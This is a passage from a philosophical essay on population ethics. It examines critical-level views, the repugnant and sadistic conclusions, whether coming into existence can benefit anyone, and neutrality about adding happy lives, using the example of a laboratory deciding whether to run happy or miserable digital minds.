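But Greaves points out that a similar problem reappears just above the critical level. Ten billion lives at +100 now have a value of 800 billion, and slightly more than eight trillion lives at +20.1 would be better. Whether that is repugnant depends on what a life at +20 is like. If it is fairly good, the result may be quite tolerable, which is a reason to set the critical level high.

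There is also a strong reason to keep the critical level low. If it is +20, thirteen lives at +10 each fall 10 short, so together they lower the value of the world by 130. One life at −100 lowers it by 120. On this view, a laboratory that had to choose would do better to run one mind in misery than thirteen minds that enjoy their lives. Arrhenius calls the implication that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare the sadistic conclusion. He also shows that the view implies something stronger. For any number of people in torment, there is some population of people with lives worth living whose existence would be worse. If ten billion people are at −100, slightly more than 120 billion at +10 would be enough.

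The average view does no better. Starting from ten people at +50, adding one mind at −100 lowers the average to 36.4, while adding six minds at +10 lowers it to 35, so the average view favors adding the mind at −100. As a compromise, some philosophers have proposed variable value views, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. The version that Arrhenius examines behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. It avoids the repugnant conclusion but still leads to the sadistic one. In one of Arrhenius's examples, a single person exists at +100, and on this view it is better to add one person at −1 than two at +1.

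Some writers think that the name "sadistic conclusion" exaggerates the problem. *Population Ethics* notes that critical-level views don't treat misery as good. They treat some mildly good lives as bad, and enough small losses add up to more than one large one. *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, calls accepting the conclusion trivial, and Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*, suggests that it may threaten critical-level views less than it seems. They are right that nobody here favors suffering, but the laboratory's choice is still very hard to defend, because the mind at −100 could reasonably resent its creation and none of the thirteen others would have anything to complain about.

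The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no critical-level view can avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions. One response is to choose a critical level only slightly above zero and accept something close to the total view. According to Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill reaches this position because of uncertainty about which moral view is right.

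None of this supports the strong asymmetry much. Someone who adopts a critical level of 20 to escape the repugnant conclusion must still accept that the mind at +100 would make the world better by 80. The critical level would have to be at least 100 to support leaving that mind uncreated, and the sadistic conclusion would then apply to very good lives.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Other philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, or at least don't treat it as decisive. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al., 2021), 29 researchers argue that an approach to population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. Spears (2021), one of the 29, explains that some signed because they think the conclusion is true, others because they are unsure but wouldn't mind if it were, and others because they think it makes no sense. Commenters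 on Spears's announcement complained that the statement relied more on its signatories' standing than on new arguments. Plant adds that it could give a misleading impression of consensus, since many philosophers still consider the total view a non-starter.

Huemer begins with four reasons to distrust our sense of repugnance. When we compare the two worlds, we may be imagining which one we would rather live in, which ignores how many people each contains. We also can't picture the difference between ten billion and ten trillion. Third, we underestimate how small amounts build up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, when we try to imagine a life that is only just good, we can easily mistake it for one that is slightly bad.

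We can partly test the point about large numbers by using smaller ones. On the total view, 1,001 minds at +0.1 are better than one mind at +100. Anyone who still finds this repugnant is probably not confused by trillions, though the other three biases might be affecting their judgment. The biases explain less of the resistance to the very repugnant conclusion, because people are shocked mainly by its ten billion lives of torment, which are clearly bad.

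Huemer's second line of argument doesn't assume the total view. It compares three worlds:

- **A:** one million people at +100.
- **A+:** the same million people at +101, and 99 million more at +1.
- **Z:** the same 100 million people as in A+, all at +3.

A+ seems better than A, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because it has higher total and average welfare and distributes welfare more equally. If both judgments are correct and "better than" is transitive, Z is also better than A. With larger numbers, the same steps lead to the repugnant conclusion.

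To resist it, we have to reject one of the steps. The average view and a critical-level view with *c* at 20 are both incompatible with the first step, so they imply that the world got worse when everyone in it became happier and some people with good lives joined them. A view like Narveson's is compatible with both steps but still ranks A above Z, because the original million are much worse off in Z and the others lose nothing by never existing. This ranking violates transitivity. Huemer replies that someone who prefers A to Z, Z to A+ and A+ to A could pay a small fee for each swap and return to where they started with less money, and that this could happen repeatedly.

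Other proofs lead to a similar choice. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite formal arguments that avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up some other principle. Greaves notes that every such impossibility theorem in her survey assumes we must avoid either the repugnant conclusion or a close variant of it. The total view violates only that assumption in each theorem, which is a considerable point in its favor.

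Arrhenius (2011), however, proves a further theorem by replacing the demand to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker demand that is harder to reject. So a philosopher can't escape all the theorems just by accepting the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who adopts the total view to escape them must also accept the very repugnant conclusion.

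## Whether coming into existence can benefit anyone

Many people reject the total view for a simpler reason than the repugnant conclusion. If a mind is never created, no one exists to miss out, so not creating it seems to be no loss.

Many person-affecting views start from two premises, according to Thornley in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. The first, the person-affecting restriction, is that no outcome beats another unless somebody fares better in it. The second, anticomparativism, is that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Comparativists reject the second premise and think that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing.

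Everyone who already exists fares equally well whether or not the laboratory runs the happy mind, so running it could be better only for the mind itself. According to anticomparativism, running it isn't better for the mind. The restriction then implies that the outcome with the mind is no better than the outcome without it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the figure of +100, so the conclusion would be the same for a super-beneficiary at +1,000,000.

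The restriction is attractive in its own right. Parfit put the idea as "what is bad must be bad for someone", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes. Suppose two minds have welfare levels of +50 and +100, and an engineer lowers the happier one to +50 without helping the other. They are now equal, but hardly anyone would call the change an improvement overall, and the obvious explanation is that it is better for nobody.

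### Broome's argument and the replies

Anticomparativism is harder to assess. 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* introduces the puzzle with the question of whether it is better for you that the First World War happened, if you would never have been born without it. Someone glad to be alive may want to say yes, but it is odd to call them better off when they wouldn't have been worse off without the war.

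John Broome gave the best-known argument for anticomparativism in 1999. Applied to Eve, the person whom Pummer's button would create for 60 happy years, it goes like this:

1. Suppose it is better for Eve to exist than never to have existed.
2. Then if Eve had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if Eve had never existed, there would have been no Eve for it to be worse for.
4. So it can't be better for Eve to exist than never to have existed.

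Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The value of existence*, reject the second step. On their account, "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. The states of affairs can be merely possible, but the person has to exist. Since Eve does exist, it can be true that never existing *is* worse for her than her actual life. It doesn't follow that never existing *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed, because then there would be no Eve to stand in the relation. Similarly, Eve may prefer her life to never having lived, although she would have had no preferences if she had never lived. The second step seems safe only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists either way.

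Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still have to explain what "better for Eve" means when Eve doesn't exist in one of the outcomes. Melinda Roberts gives people who never exist a welfare level of zero, so that we can compare the numbers as usual. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this makes no sense, since someone who doesn't exist can't have a welfare level. They suggest asking instead what Eve's guardian angel would prefer for her sake. The angel would prefer that Eve exist, while the guardian angel of Zeke, whose 60 years contain only suffering, would prefer that he never existed.

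This test is unlikely to convince an anticomparativist, who can reply that an angel with nobody to guard has no reason to prefer anything. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz acknowledge that the test may also be circular. If preferring something for Eve's sake just means preferring what is better for her, the test assumes what it is meant to explain. But their objection to Broome's second step doesn't depend on the angel.

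Greaves and Cusbert (2022), in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence*, think that Broome's argument proves too much. Suppose a laboratory could have run a mind called Connie at a welfare level of +20 or +10, but did neither. The first option seems better for Connie than the second, and anticomparativists normally agree, because she would exist in both. But Connie doesn't exist, so if nothing can be better for someone who doesn't exist, the first option isn't better for her. And if the truth of such comparisons doesn't depend on which possibility comes about, nothing could be better for anyone who might not have existed, which includes all of us.

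Greaves and Cusbert therefore treat the claim that the first option is better for Connie as a comparison between two ways things could go for her. The comparison can be true even if she never exists, and never existing is one of the ways things could go. Whether a happy life is better than that is a question about value, which they argue metaphysics can't settle in either direction and which they don't try to settle themselves.

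In 1984, Parfit took a third approach, accepting that existing isn't better for Eve than never existing, but thinking that causing her to exist could still be *good* for her. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, similarly holds that we can create things that are good for people by creating the people, but can't make them better off than they would otherwise have been. This view fits how many of us think about a happy life, but it doesn't satisfy the person-affecting restriction, which requires an outcome to be *better* for someone. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, calls principles like the restriction "narrow" and proposes replacing them with "wide" ones that count the benefits of being created.

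The dispute matters because comparativism reverses the argument about idle hardware. If running the happy mind is better for that mind and equally good for everyone else, the restriction allows the outcome to be better. The Pareto principle, one of the least controversial in ethics, then implies that it is better. The principle says that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. So a comparativist can care only about what is better for individuals and still agree with the total view that running the happy mind would improve the world. The conclusion that leaving the hardware idle is no loss depends on anticomparativism as well as the restriction.

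Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that comparativism, combined with a version of the Pareto principle and some concern for equality, leads to the repugnant conclusion by much the same steps as Huemer's argument from A to A+ to Z. They add that some people will see this as a reason to resist comparativism, and others as a new argument for the repugnant conclusion.

### The miserable mind

Broome's argument doesn't depend on Eve's being happy. If existing were worse for Zeke, then never existing would have been better for him, but there would have been no Zeke for it to be better for. So if the argument works, existing can't be worse for Zeke either. As Thornley points out, this and the restriction together imply that running the mind at −100 makes the outcome no worse than leaving the hardware off. The two premises meant to explain why we have no reason to create the happy mind therefore also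 remove the reason not to create the miserable one, at least if that reason comes from making the outcome worse.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe an even more troubling case. We can ensure either that everyone in the future has an excellent life or that everyone has a hellish one. The two possible future populations are the same size but consist of different people, and people alive now fare equally well either way. Neither future is better for any of the future people, since each of them would exist in only one. The premises therefore imply that the excellent future isn't better than the hellish one. They also imply that a laboratory that had to run either the mind at +100 or the mind at −100 wouldn't improve the outcome by choosing the first. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept both premises, and most philosophers who deny comparativism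 have given up the restriction.

Comparativists must loosen the restriction too. If the laboratory sensibly leaves the miserable mind uncreated, nobody exists for whom that was the better choice, because the only one who would have benefited never ran. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz adopt a suggestion from Nils Holtug, on which an outcome can be better only if it *would* be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two outcomes. This wide restriction still implies, for example, that adding a mind at +10 can't make the world worse, since it would be worse for nobody. That rules out both the average view and any critical-level view with a positive critical level.

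The procreative asymmetry would follow more naturally if existing were worse than never existing for a miserable mind but not better for a happy one. However, Broome's argument applies equally to both.

### Benatar's table

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), the philosopher David Benatar builds an asymmetry into the values of pain and pleasure. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out its four claims, which apply to a digital mind as follows:

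| | If the mind exists | If it never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody is deprived |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain, and no worse with respect to pleasure, because an uncreated mind isn't deprived of anything. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, and that we should not have children.

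Benatar's reasoning goes far beyond the procreative asymmetry, which allows the laboratory to run the happy mind. If the mind at +100 would have a single headache in a thousand blissful years, his reasoning implies that creating it would harm it. Engineers might be able to build a mind that never feels pain or suffers any other misfortune. The table would then give no reason for or against running it.

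One objection is that "good" is better than "not bad", so existing is better than never existing with respect to pleasure. Benatar answers with an analogy between two people, Sick, who is often ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who is never ill but can't recover quickly. The ability to recover quickly is good for Sick, but it doesn't make Sick better off than Healthy. The analogy is weak, because quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy for illness. Pleasure isn't merely a remedy, and a mind could enjoy it without any prior lack.

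It is also unclear for whom the absence of pain is good. If it is good for the uncreated mind, Benatar needs an answer to Broome, and critics ask why the absence of pleasure isn't equally bad for that mind. If it is good without being good for anyone, the table doesn't show that creation harms the one created. A critic could also restore the symmetry by calling the absence of pain merely "not bad".

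Benatar replies that the table is a claim about value, not logic, and that rejecting it would undermine several judgments it explains. One is that we are sad about people suffering in a distant land but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Another is that we have a duty not to create unhappy people but no duty to create happy ones. This second judgment is close to the claim in dispute, so the table can't give it much independent support. Someone who shares all these judgments might also prefer an explanation that doesn't imply that every ordinary life is a harm.

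### Nebel's conditional goods

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel presents a view called asymmetric comparativism. On this view, a miserable life is worse for someone than never existing, but a happy life is incommensurable with never existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

Nebel begins with early death. Ziggy is a zygote, which Nebel assumes is already a human being, and Addie is 20. An asteroid may kill them both tomorrow. If it misses, both will live happily to 80. Many people think the asteroid would be worse for Addie, although Ziggy would lose twenty more years of happiness. Now suppose both would instead be miserable until they died at 80. The asteroid then seems better for Ziggy, who would be spared twenty more years of misery. So a very early death seems less bad than a later one when it prevents happiness, but no less good when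 it prevents misery.

To explain this, Nebel uses the idea of a conditional desire, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. If your nose itches, you satisfy the desire by scratching it, and the desire is frustrated if you can't. If your nose never itches, the desire is cancelled. It is rational to prefer having no itch to having one you can't scratch, but you needn't prefer an itch that you scratch to having no itch. Satisfaction and cancellation are both better than frustration, but neither has to be better than the other.

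Nebel thinks that some things are good for us in the same conditional way. Achieving your ambitions is good for you if you have them, but it may be no better for you than never having had them. Ziggy has no ambitions yet, so his death would cancel many of the goods in his future, while Addie's death would frustrate many of hers. Nebel extends the idea to existence by suggesting that everything good for someone may be good only on some condition that requires them to exist. For example, pleasure may be good only for things that are, or have been, conscious. This would explain why nobody regrets, for the sake of a rock or an idle server, that it feels no pleasure.

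If all goods are conditional in this way, a happy life satisfies them, a miserable life frustrates them, and never existing cancels them. A miserable life is therefore worse for someone than never existing, but a happy life is not better. Unlike the argument from the two premises, this view implies both halves of the asymmetry.

The example of early death may be less useful for digital minds. Nebel suggests that if death matters less the sooner it comes after someone begins to exist, it is natural to think that never existing isn't bad at all. Pummer, in *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, also argues for a kind of continuity between the value of surviving and the value of coming into existence. But a digital mind could start with an adult's memories, plans and attachments. Deleting it after one second would frustrate its plans just as Addie's death would frustrate hers, so the badness of its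 death wouldn't shrink to zero as its life got shorter. Someone who thinks a one-second life differs little from no life might conclude that never running this mind is bad for it too. Nebel can reply that deletion frustrates its plans while never running it cancels them, but he can no longer support his view by appealing to a gradual decline in the badness of death.

The view may also lead back to Benatar's conclusion. Nearly every happy life includes some frustration. If the frustrations make the life worse than never existing in some respects, and the satisfactions don't make it better in any, then the life seems worse overall. Similarly, creating a million happy minds and one miserable mind would be worse for the miserable one and better for nobody.

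Nebel responds that an option can be worse in one respect and better in none without being worse overall. Suppose a laboratory must run one of three programs, each of which creates two of three possible minds:

| | Ida | Joe | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | +50 | +60 | Never exists |
| Program B | +60 | Never exists | +50 |
| Program C | Never exists | +50 | +60 |

Program B is better than A for Ida. Joe and Kay each exist in only one of those two programs, and on Nebel's view a happy life is incommensurable with never existing, so B isn't worse than A for anyone. By the same reasoning, C is better than B for Kay and worse for no one, and A is better than C for Joe and worse for no one. If being better for someone and worse for no one were enough to make a program better overall, B would be better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, which is a circle. So if happy lives and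 nonexistence are incommensurable, the principle behind the objection must be false.

This blocks the objection, but it doesn't explain when a life's satisfactions make up for its frustrations, or how many happy minds would make it acceptable to create a miserable one. Nebel acknowledges that a complete theory would have to answer such questions. Nebel aims to show how asymmetric comparativism could be true, and doubts that any argument would persuade people who don't already share the intuitions behind it. A simple hedonist, for example, will say that pleasure is unconditionally good, and that the happy mind at +100 is better off than if it had never run.

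### Losses without victims

People who say that leaving a happy mind uncreated is no loss may mean that nobody is worse off, which is correct on most of the views above. Even Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, who think that the happy mind would benefit from existing, deny that anyone is worse off if it never exists. However, Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, argues that not coming into existence can, in an important sense, harm a person. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, discuss Ingmar Persson's similar view that people who never exist are merely possible beings for whom things can still be worse.

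But an outcome might be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit imagines that we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when the last of us dies. There are no future people for whom this is worse. Parfit still thinks it would probably be very much worse, given how good life could become over the next million or billion years. He admits that the opposite view isn't obviously mistaken, because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one.

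Anticomparativists hold that existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. On this view, a hellish future is no worse for anyone than an excellent one, yet it is clearly the worse future. An anticomparativist who agrees accepts that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and so can't infer that leaving a happy mind uncreated is no loss merely because nobody is deprived. They could still say that misery makes an outcome worse while missing happiness does not, but that is a claim about the value of happiness, which the absence of a victim doesn't establish.

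## Whether adding a happy life can be neutral

In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) uses "the intuition of neutrality" for the belief that adding a person to the world makes it neither better nor worse if everything else stays the same. Someone can hold this belief without taking any view on whether existence benefits people. Broome shares the intuition but argues that we have to give it up.

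The intuition of neutrality doesn't cover every life. Adding a life full of suffering is bad, and some people think that adding an extremely good life is good. The neutral range is the range of welfare levels at which adding someone makes the world neither better nor worse. It may or may not have an upper limit. If it starts at zero and has no upper limit, neutrality implies the strong evaluative asymmetry.

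Broome argues against explaining the intuition by saying that the world has enough people and each new one uses resources the rest of us need. People who already exist also use resources every year they go on living, yet we work hard to keep them alive. The explanation also doesn't apply to the idle-hardware case, where there is no shortage.

### Why "neutral" can't mean "equally good"

Suppose a laboratory can leave its hardware off, run a mind at a welfare level of +40, or run the same mind in better conditions at +80. If "neutral" means "equally good" and both levels are neutral, then the world with the mind at +40 and the world with the mind at +80 are each exactly as good as the world without it, and so exactly as good as each other. But the world with the mind at +80 is better, since it is better for the mind and the same for everyone else. So at most one welfare level can be neutral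 in this sense, which leaves a single critical level instead of a neutral range.

Frick shows that the problem gets worse if we assume that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The world without the mind is not worse than the world with the mind at +80, which is better than the world with the mind at +40. So the world without the mind must be better than the world with it at +40. By the same reasoning, if we start from a mind at +1,000, the world without the mind is also better than the world with it at +80. Since there is no obvious limit to how well a life can go, creating no mind would be better than creating a happy one, however happy. Frick remarks that even Benatar wouldn't say this about a blissful life with nothing bad in it.

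### Incommensurable worlds

The way to avoid this problem is to drop that assumption and treat the worlds as incommensurable, as Nebel does with a happy life and never existing. Broome illustrates the idea with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. The options involve such different values that plausibly neither was better, but calling them exactly equal would be odd.

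In a chapter of *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, a collection edited by Campbell and Torpman (2023), Katie Steele gives the example of a wilderness holiday and a city break, which may be incommensurable. Some extra spending money improves the city break but needn't make it better than the wilderness holiday. Similarly, the world without the mind can be incommensurable with both the world where it lives at +40 and the world where it lives at +80, even though the +80 world is better than the +40 world. There is no contradiction, because "neither better nor worse than" isn't transitive.

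But it is unclear why the worlds should be incommensurable. Patriotism and love of one's mother are different values, whereas the laboratory's options seem to differ only in how much of one value they contain. Frick similarly objects that, although we may be unable to say exactly how Shakespeare compares with Bach because literature and music are so different, it isn't clear that a mere difference in population size has the same effect. If it did, it should also be hard to compare a world with an extra miserable mind to a world without one, but that comparison isn't hard.

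Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, offers an explanation that doesn't require a clash of values. On his account, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it, and the two are incommensurable if we are permitted to prefer either. One person might want happy people added once their welfare exceeds a certain level, while another sets that level much higher, and neither need be mistaken. Adding misery can be different, because nobody may reasonably prefer to add it. This removes the mystery, but a supporter of the total view will deny that it is reasonable to prefer the empty machine to the happy mind.

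### Greedy neutrality

Broome thinks incommensurability creates a worse problem, which he calls greediness. Here are four possible worlds, each with one existing person:

| World | Existing person | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | +50 | Never exists |
| D | +45 | +50 |
| E | +50 | +40 |
| F | +45 | Never exists |

World D is better than E because the mind gains 10 while the person loses only 5, welfare is more equal, and the worst-off individual has 45 instead of 40. If adding the mind at +40 is neutral, E is not worse than A. D can't be worse than A either, because if A were better than D, which is better than E, A would be better than E.

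But in D the existing person has 5 less than in A, which is bad, and a mind has been added at a neutral level. A bad thing and a neutral thing should add up to something bad. Instead, the addition somehow keeps the loss from making D worse than A.

Neutrality can also cancel out gains. World D is F with a neutral mind added, so D is not better than F. Since D is better than E, E can't be better than F either. Yet E differs from F only in that the existing person gains 5 and a mind is added at a neutral level.

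Large additions of people can neutralize losses much larger than 5. Broome estimates that global warming will kill tens of millions of people over the centuries. It will also change how many people ever live, because the dead would have had descendants and mass migration affects birth rates. If these changes are neutral but greedy, we may have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad on the whole. Broome finds this conclusion absurd, so he gives up the neutral range.

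Software could change the population much faster than the climate can. A company might ruin the lives of a million people while creating billions of mildly happy minds. If adding those minds is neutral, the company could argue that the result is no worse than if it had done nothing. On the total view, it could argue that the result is better. Many people adopt neutrality because they don't want new lives to make up for harm to existing ones, but neutrality protects existing people less than they might expect.

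In *Neutrality about creating good lives*, Steele (2022) makes this point against critics of longtermism, the view that we should give the distant future great weight in our decisions. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued that if neutrality is right, the trillions of people who might live in the future can't swamp our moral calculations. Steele replies that enough added lives can offset any loss to people alive now, and also any gain. For example, world peace followed by a long and happy future would be far better for existing people than human extinction. But that future would contain so many extra people that the two outcomes may well be incommensurable, in which case peace isn't better. Steele suggests that offsetting gains in this way is more disturbing than offsetting losses.

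### Replies to the charge of greediness

Rabinowicz accepts greediness and denies that it is a fault. A neutral addition makes the world neither better nor worse, and nothing in that definition rules out offsetting. Offsetting would be impossible if a neutral addition left the value of the world exactly as it was, like adding zero to a sum, but we have already seen that neutrality can't mean this if there is a range of neutral levels. The holiday example supports him. Switching from the city break to the wilderness makes the trip neither better nor worse, and this may still be true if the traveller loses a little money by switching, yet nobody concludes from this that the two holidays must be comparable.

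This seems to me a good answer to the charge of incoherence. It gives less support to people who use neutrality to justify ignoring effects on the population. If adding lives can offset other changes, we can't leave those additions out when we decide whether a policy is good.

Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's alternative, a single neutral level whose location is vague, is just as greedy. If the level is below 45, D is better than A, and if it is above 45, D is worse. If the vagueness extends to both sides of 45, it is indeterminate whether the existing person's loss makes D worse overall. The same will often be true of large events such as global warming. It isn't obvious that this is easier to believe than incommensurability, and it is no more help to someone who has to choose between the two worlds.

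Other defenders restrict neutrality. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, agrees that Broome's argument defeats the unrestricted version, but thinks we can keep neutrality for cases where no other outcome would be better still for the added people. World E fails this test when D is available, because the mind has 40 in E and could have had 50. We can then no longer assume that E is not worse than A, which the argument about D requires. The drawback is that how E compares with A seems to depend on whether a third option exists.

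Finally, neutrality might still be true as a claim about what we owe. Broome allows that a couple could do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. This is close to Pummer's position. The arguments about greediness don't apply to it, because they all concern which outcomes are better.

### Minds above the neutral range

Rabinowicz turns the neutral range into a formula he calls neutral-range utilitarianism. For each level *c* in the range, we subtract *c* from everyone's welfare and add up the results, as on a critical-level view. One world is better than another only if it has the higher sum for every *c* in the range. Adding a life at welfare *w* without affecting anyone else is therefore good if *w* − *c* is positive for every *c* in the range, and bad if it is negative for every *c*. If the sign varies, the addition is neutral.

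With a range from 0 to 100, the formula gives these verdicts:

| Welfare of the new mind | *w* − *c* when *c* is 0 | *w* − *c* when *c* is 100 | Adding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | −200 | Bad |
| +60 | +60 | −40 | Neutral |
| +1,000 | +1,000 | +900 | Good |

The happy mind in the idle-hardware case, at +100, is exactly at the upper bound. Adding it counts as neutral because *w* − *c* is zero rather than positive when *c* is 100.

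The formula fits the restricted asymmetry that Frick mentions, which leaves a reason to create lives above the range. Frick reports that Parfit proposed something similar in unpublished work, where a new life makes the world better overall if it is above a "High Level". Unlike the formula, Parfit's proposal implies that even a life below that level makes the world better in one respect.

Suppose the best human lives reach about +100. Someone with this range could be neutral about every human birth so far and still think that not creating a mind at +1,000 forgoes an improvement of at least 900. Neutrality about creating happy children therefore doesn't commit anyone to neutrality about creating super-beneficiaries.

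Only some of the routes to super-beneficiaries would matter on this view, though. Copying happy minds increases their number without making each one happier. A million minds at +60 give a sum of 60 million when *c* is 0 and −40 million when *c* is 100, so adding them is neutral, just as adding one is. A wider range of pleasures or a much longer life could raise a single mind's welfare above 100. If 80 years of a certain kind of life are worth +60, and welfare simply adds up over time, then 8,000 years of it are worth +6,000. Running one mind for 8,000 years would therefore be good, while running a hundred minds for 80 years each would be neutral, even though both plans contain the same amount and kind of experience. On the total view, the two plans are equally good.

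Given that result, much depends on where one life ends and another begins. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, objects that if the identity of a life is all-or-nothing, a view like this implies that cutting one synapse and erasing one faint memory could make a population significantly worse.

All of this assumes that the range has an upper limit. Rabinowicz's version has one, but Steele suspects that many people who like neutrality have in mind a range without one, so that no life, however good, makes the world better merely by being added. The thought behind neutrality is that we care about the people there are and have no interest in having more of them, which gives us no level at which we should start to care. Anyone who gives the range a limit has to explain why a mind's happiness counts in favor of adding it at +1,000 but not at +60. They can't answer that the life at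 +1,000 is good for the mind that lives it, since that is also true at +60. Frick presses this objection against critical levels, and it applies to ranges too.

### Where to put the bounds

The lower bound of the neutral range can't sensibly be below zero, because adding some miserable lives would then be neutral. If it is above zero, adding some lives worth living counts as bad, and the sadistic conclusion returns in full. Rabinowicz therefore sees strong reason to set it at exactly zero.

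Even then, a weaker form of the sadistic conclusion remains. Suppose *c* ranges from 0 to 100, and a laboratory can run either one mind at −100 or six minds at +60 each. When *c* is 0, the six minds total 360 and the miserable mind −100. When *c* is 100, the six total −240 and the miserable mind −200. The ranking changes with *c*, so neither option is better, and the laboratory would not bring about a worse outcome by running the miserable mind. Rabinowicz concedes that results of this kind may seem implausible.

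A low upper bound brings back something like the repugnant conclusion. If the range runs from 0 to 5, more than 950 billion minds at +6 would be better than ten billion at +100. Raising the bound to 100 prevents this, although a big enough population at +0.1 is still not *worse* than the ten billion. But a wider range makes more worlds incommensurable, which makes neutrality greedier. With no upper bound, adding even a mind at +1,000,000 is neutral.

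Thornley proves that greediness can be extreme. In one example, heaven has ten billion minds at +1,000 and hell has ten billion at −1,000. Heaven then gains 223 billion minds at +10, whose lives contain some pleasures and no pains. With a range from 0 to 100, heaven is no longer better than hell, because its sum is lower when *c* is 100. Thornley shows that every critical-range view implies either that adding enough pleasant lives to heaven makes it no better than hell, or that adding slightly bad lives to hell makes it no worse than heaven.

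The bounds also create sudden jumps. One mind at +101 is not worse than a trillion minds at +99, because the trillion minds have a negative sum when *c* is 100. Yet each of the trillion might differ from the one mind only in being slightly less happy. Thornley argues that critical-range views imply a jump of this kind, either between happy lives or between miserable ones.

Making the bounds vague might soften the jumps, since it would then be unclear whether a mind at about +100 is a neutral addition or a good one. Broome has argued that the bounds can't be vague in this way. If it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, he thinks, it must also be unclear whether the second is better than the first. But adding a mind at about +100 clearly doesn't make the world worse, so on his view it can't be unclear whether adding it makes the world better. Rabinowicz rejects the principle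 with an example from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is the better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other one isn't. Vague bounds therefore seem possible, though they don't help with the minds at −100 and +60, which are nowhere near a bound.

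Rabinowicz suggests a different solution for anyone troubled by the sadistic result. Perhaps a range of lives are neither better nor worse *for the one who lives them* than never existing, and only these are neutral additions. Any life worth living would then make the world better, and adding good lives would always be better than adding bad ones. This fits a principle that Thornley discusses with reference to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, that a life is good for the population if and only if it is good for the one who lives it. But it gives up neutrality about happy lives, so if the mind at +100 has a life worth living, the laboratory makes the world better by running it.

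Thornley proposes dropping the critical range and instead treating the weights of goods and bads within a life as imprecise. There may be no exact rate at which a year of love makes up for a month of pain, so we should compare lives and populations on every reasonable set of weights. Adding a dull or turbulent life might be positive on some sets and negative on others, which makes it neutral in a sense. Adding a life with some good and nothing bad is positive on all of them. On this view, a mind incapable of suffering wouldn't need to be superhumanly happy for its existence to improve the world.

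## How defenders explain the asymmetry

A neutral range of welfare levels that starts at zero and has no upper limit fits the asymmetry but doesn't explain it. Anyone who doubts that the laboratory may choose not to create the happy mind will also doubt that creating it is neutral.

Frick thinks a good explanation of the asymmetry has to answer two objections. The first is that we have reason to benefit people who already exist, for example by saving their lives, so we should also have reason to benefit someone by creating them. The second is that if we have reason not to create a life because it would be bad, we should have reason to create one because it would be good. Both objections depend only on a happy life being good for the one who lives it, not on existing being better for someone than never existing.

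Frick points out that even if reasons not to harm are stronger than reasons to benefit, this doesn't fully explain the asymmetry. The reason not to create a miserable mind seems about as strong as the reason not to make an existing mind miserable. If creating a mind were just another way of harming or benefiting it, the reason to create a happy mind should also be about as strong as the reason to give an existing mind the same benefit. Defenders of the asymmetry think there is no such reason to create a happy mind, so they have to explain why creation removes the reason to benefit but not the reason to avoid harm.

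### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick traces the difficulty to the assumption that we should promote welfare, or bring as much of it into existence as possible. On this assumption, there is no deep difference between raising an existing mind's welfare by 100 and creating a new mind with a welfare of 100. Some philosophers avoid this result by counting only the welfare of people who exist now, or of people who will exist whatever we do, but they still treat welfare as something to promote.

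Frick objects that promoting welfare treats people as interchangeable containers for it. Welfare matters because people matter, not the other way round. Frick uses this idea to argue for the happy half of the asymmetry. Applied to the laboratory, the argument goes like this:

1. It matters whether a mind is happy only because the mind itself matters.
2. A mind matters because it has moral status, which it has because of properties such as being able to choose its own ends.
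3. A mind that never exists has no properties, so it has no moral status.
4. If the laboratory never runs the happy mind, it is therefore of no moral concern that this mind isn't happy.
5. If the mind's happiness were a reason to run it, ignoring that reason would be of moral concern. So its happiness is no reason to run it.

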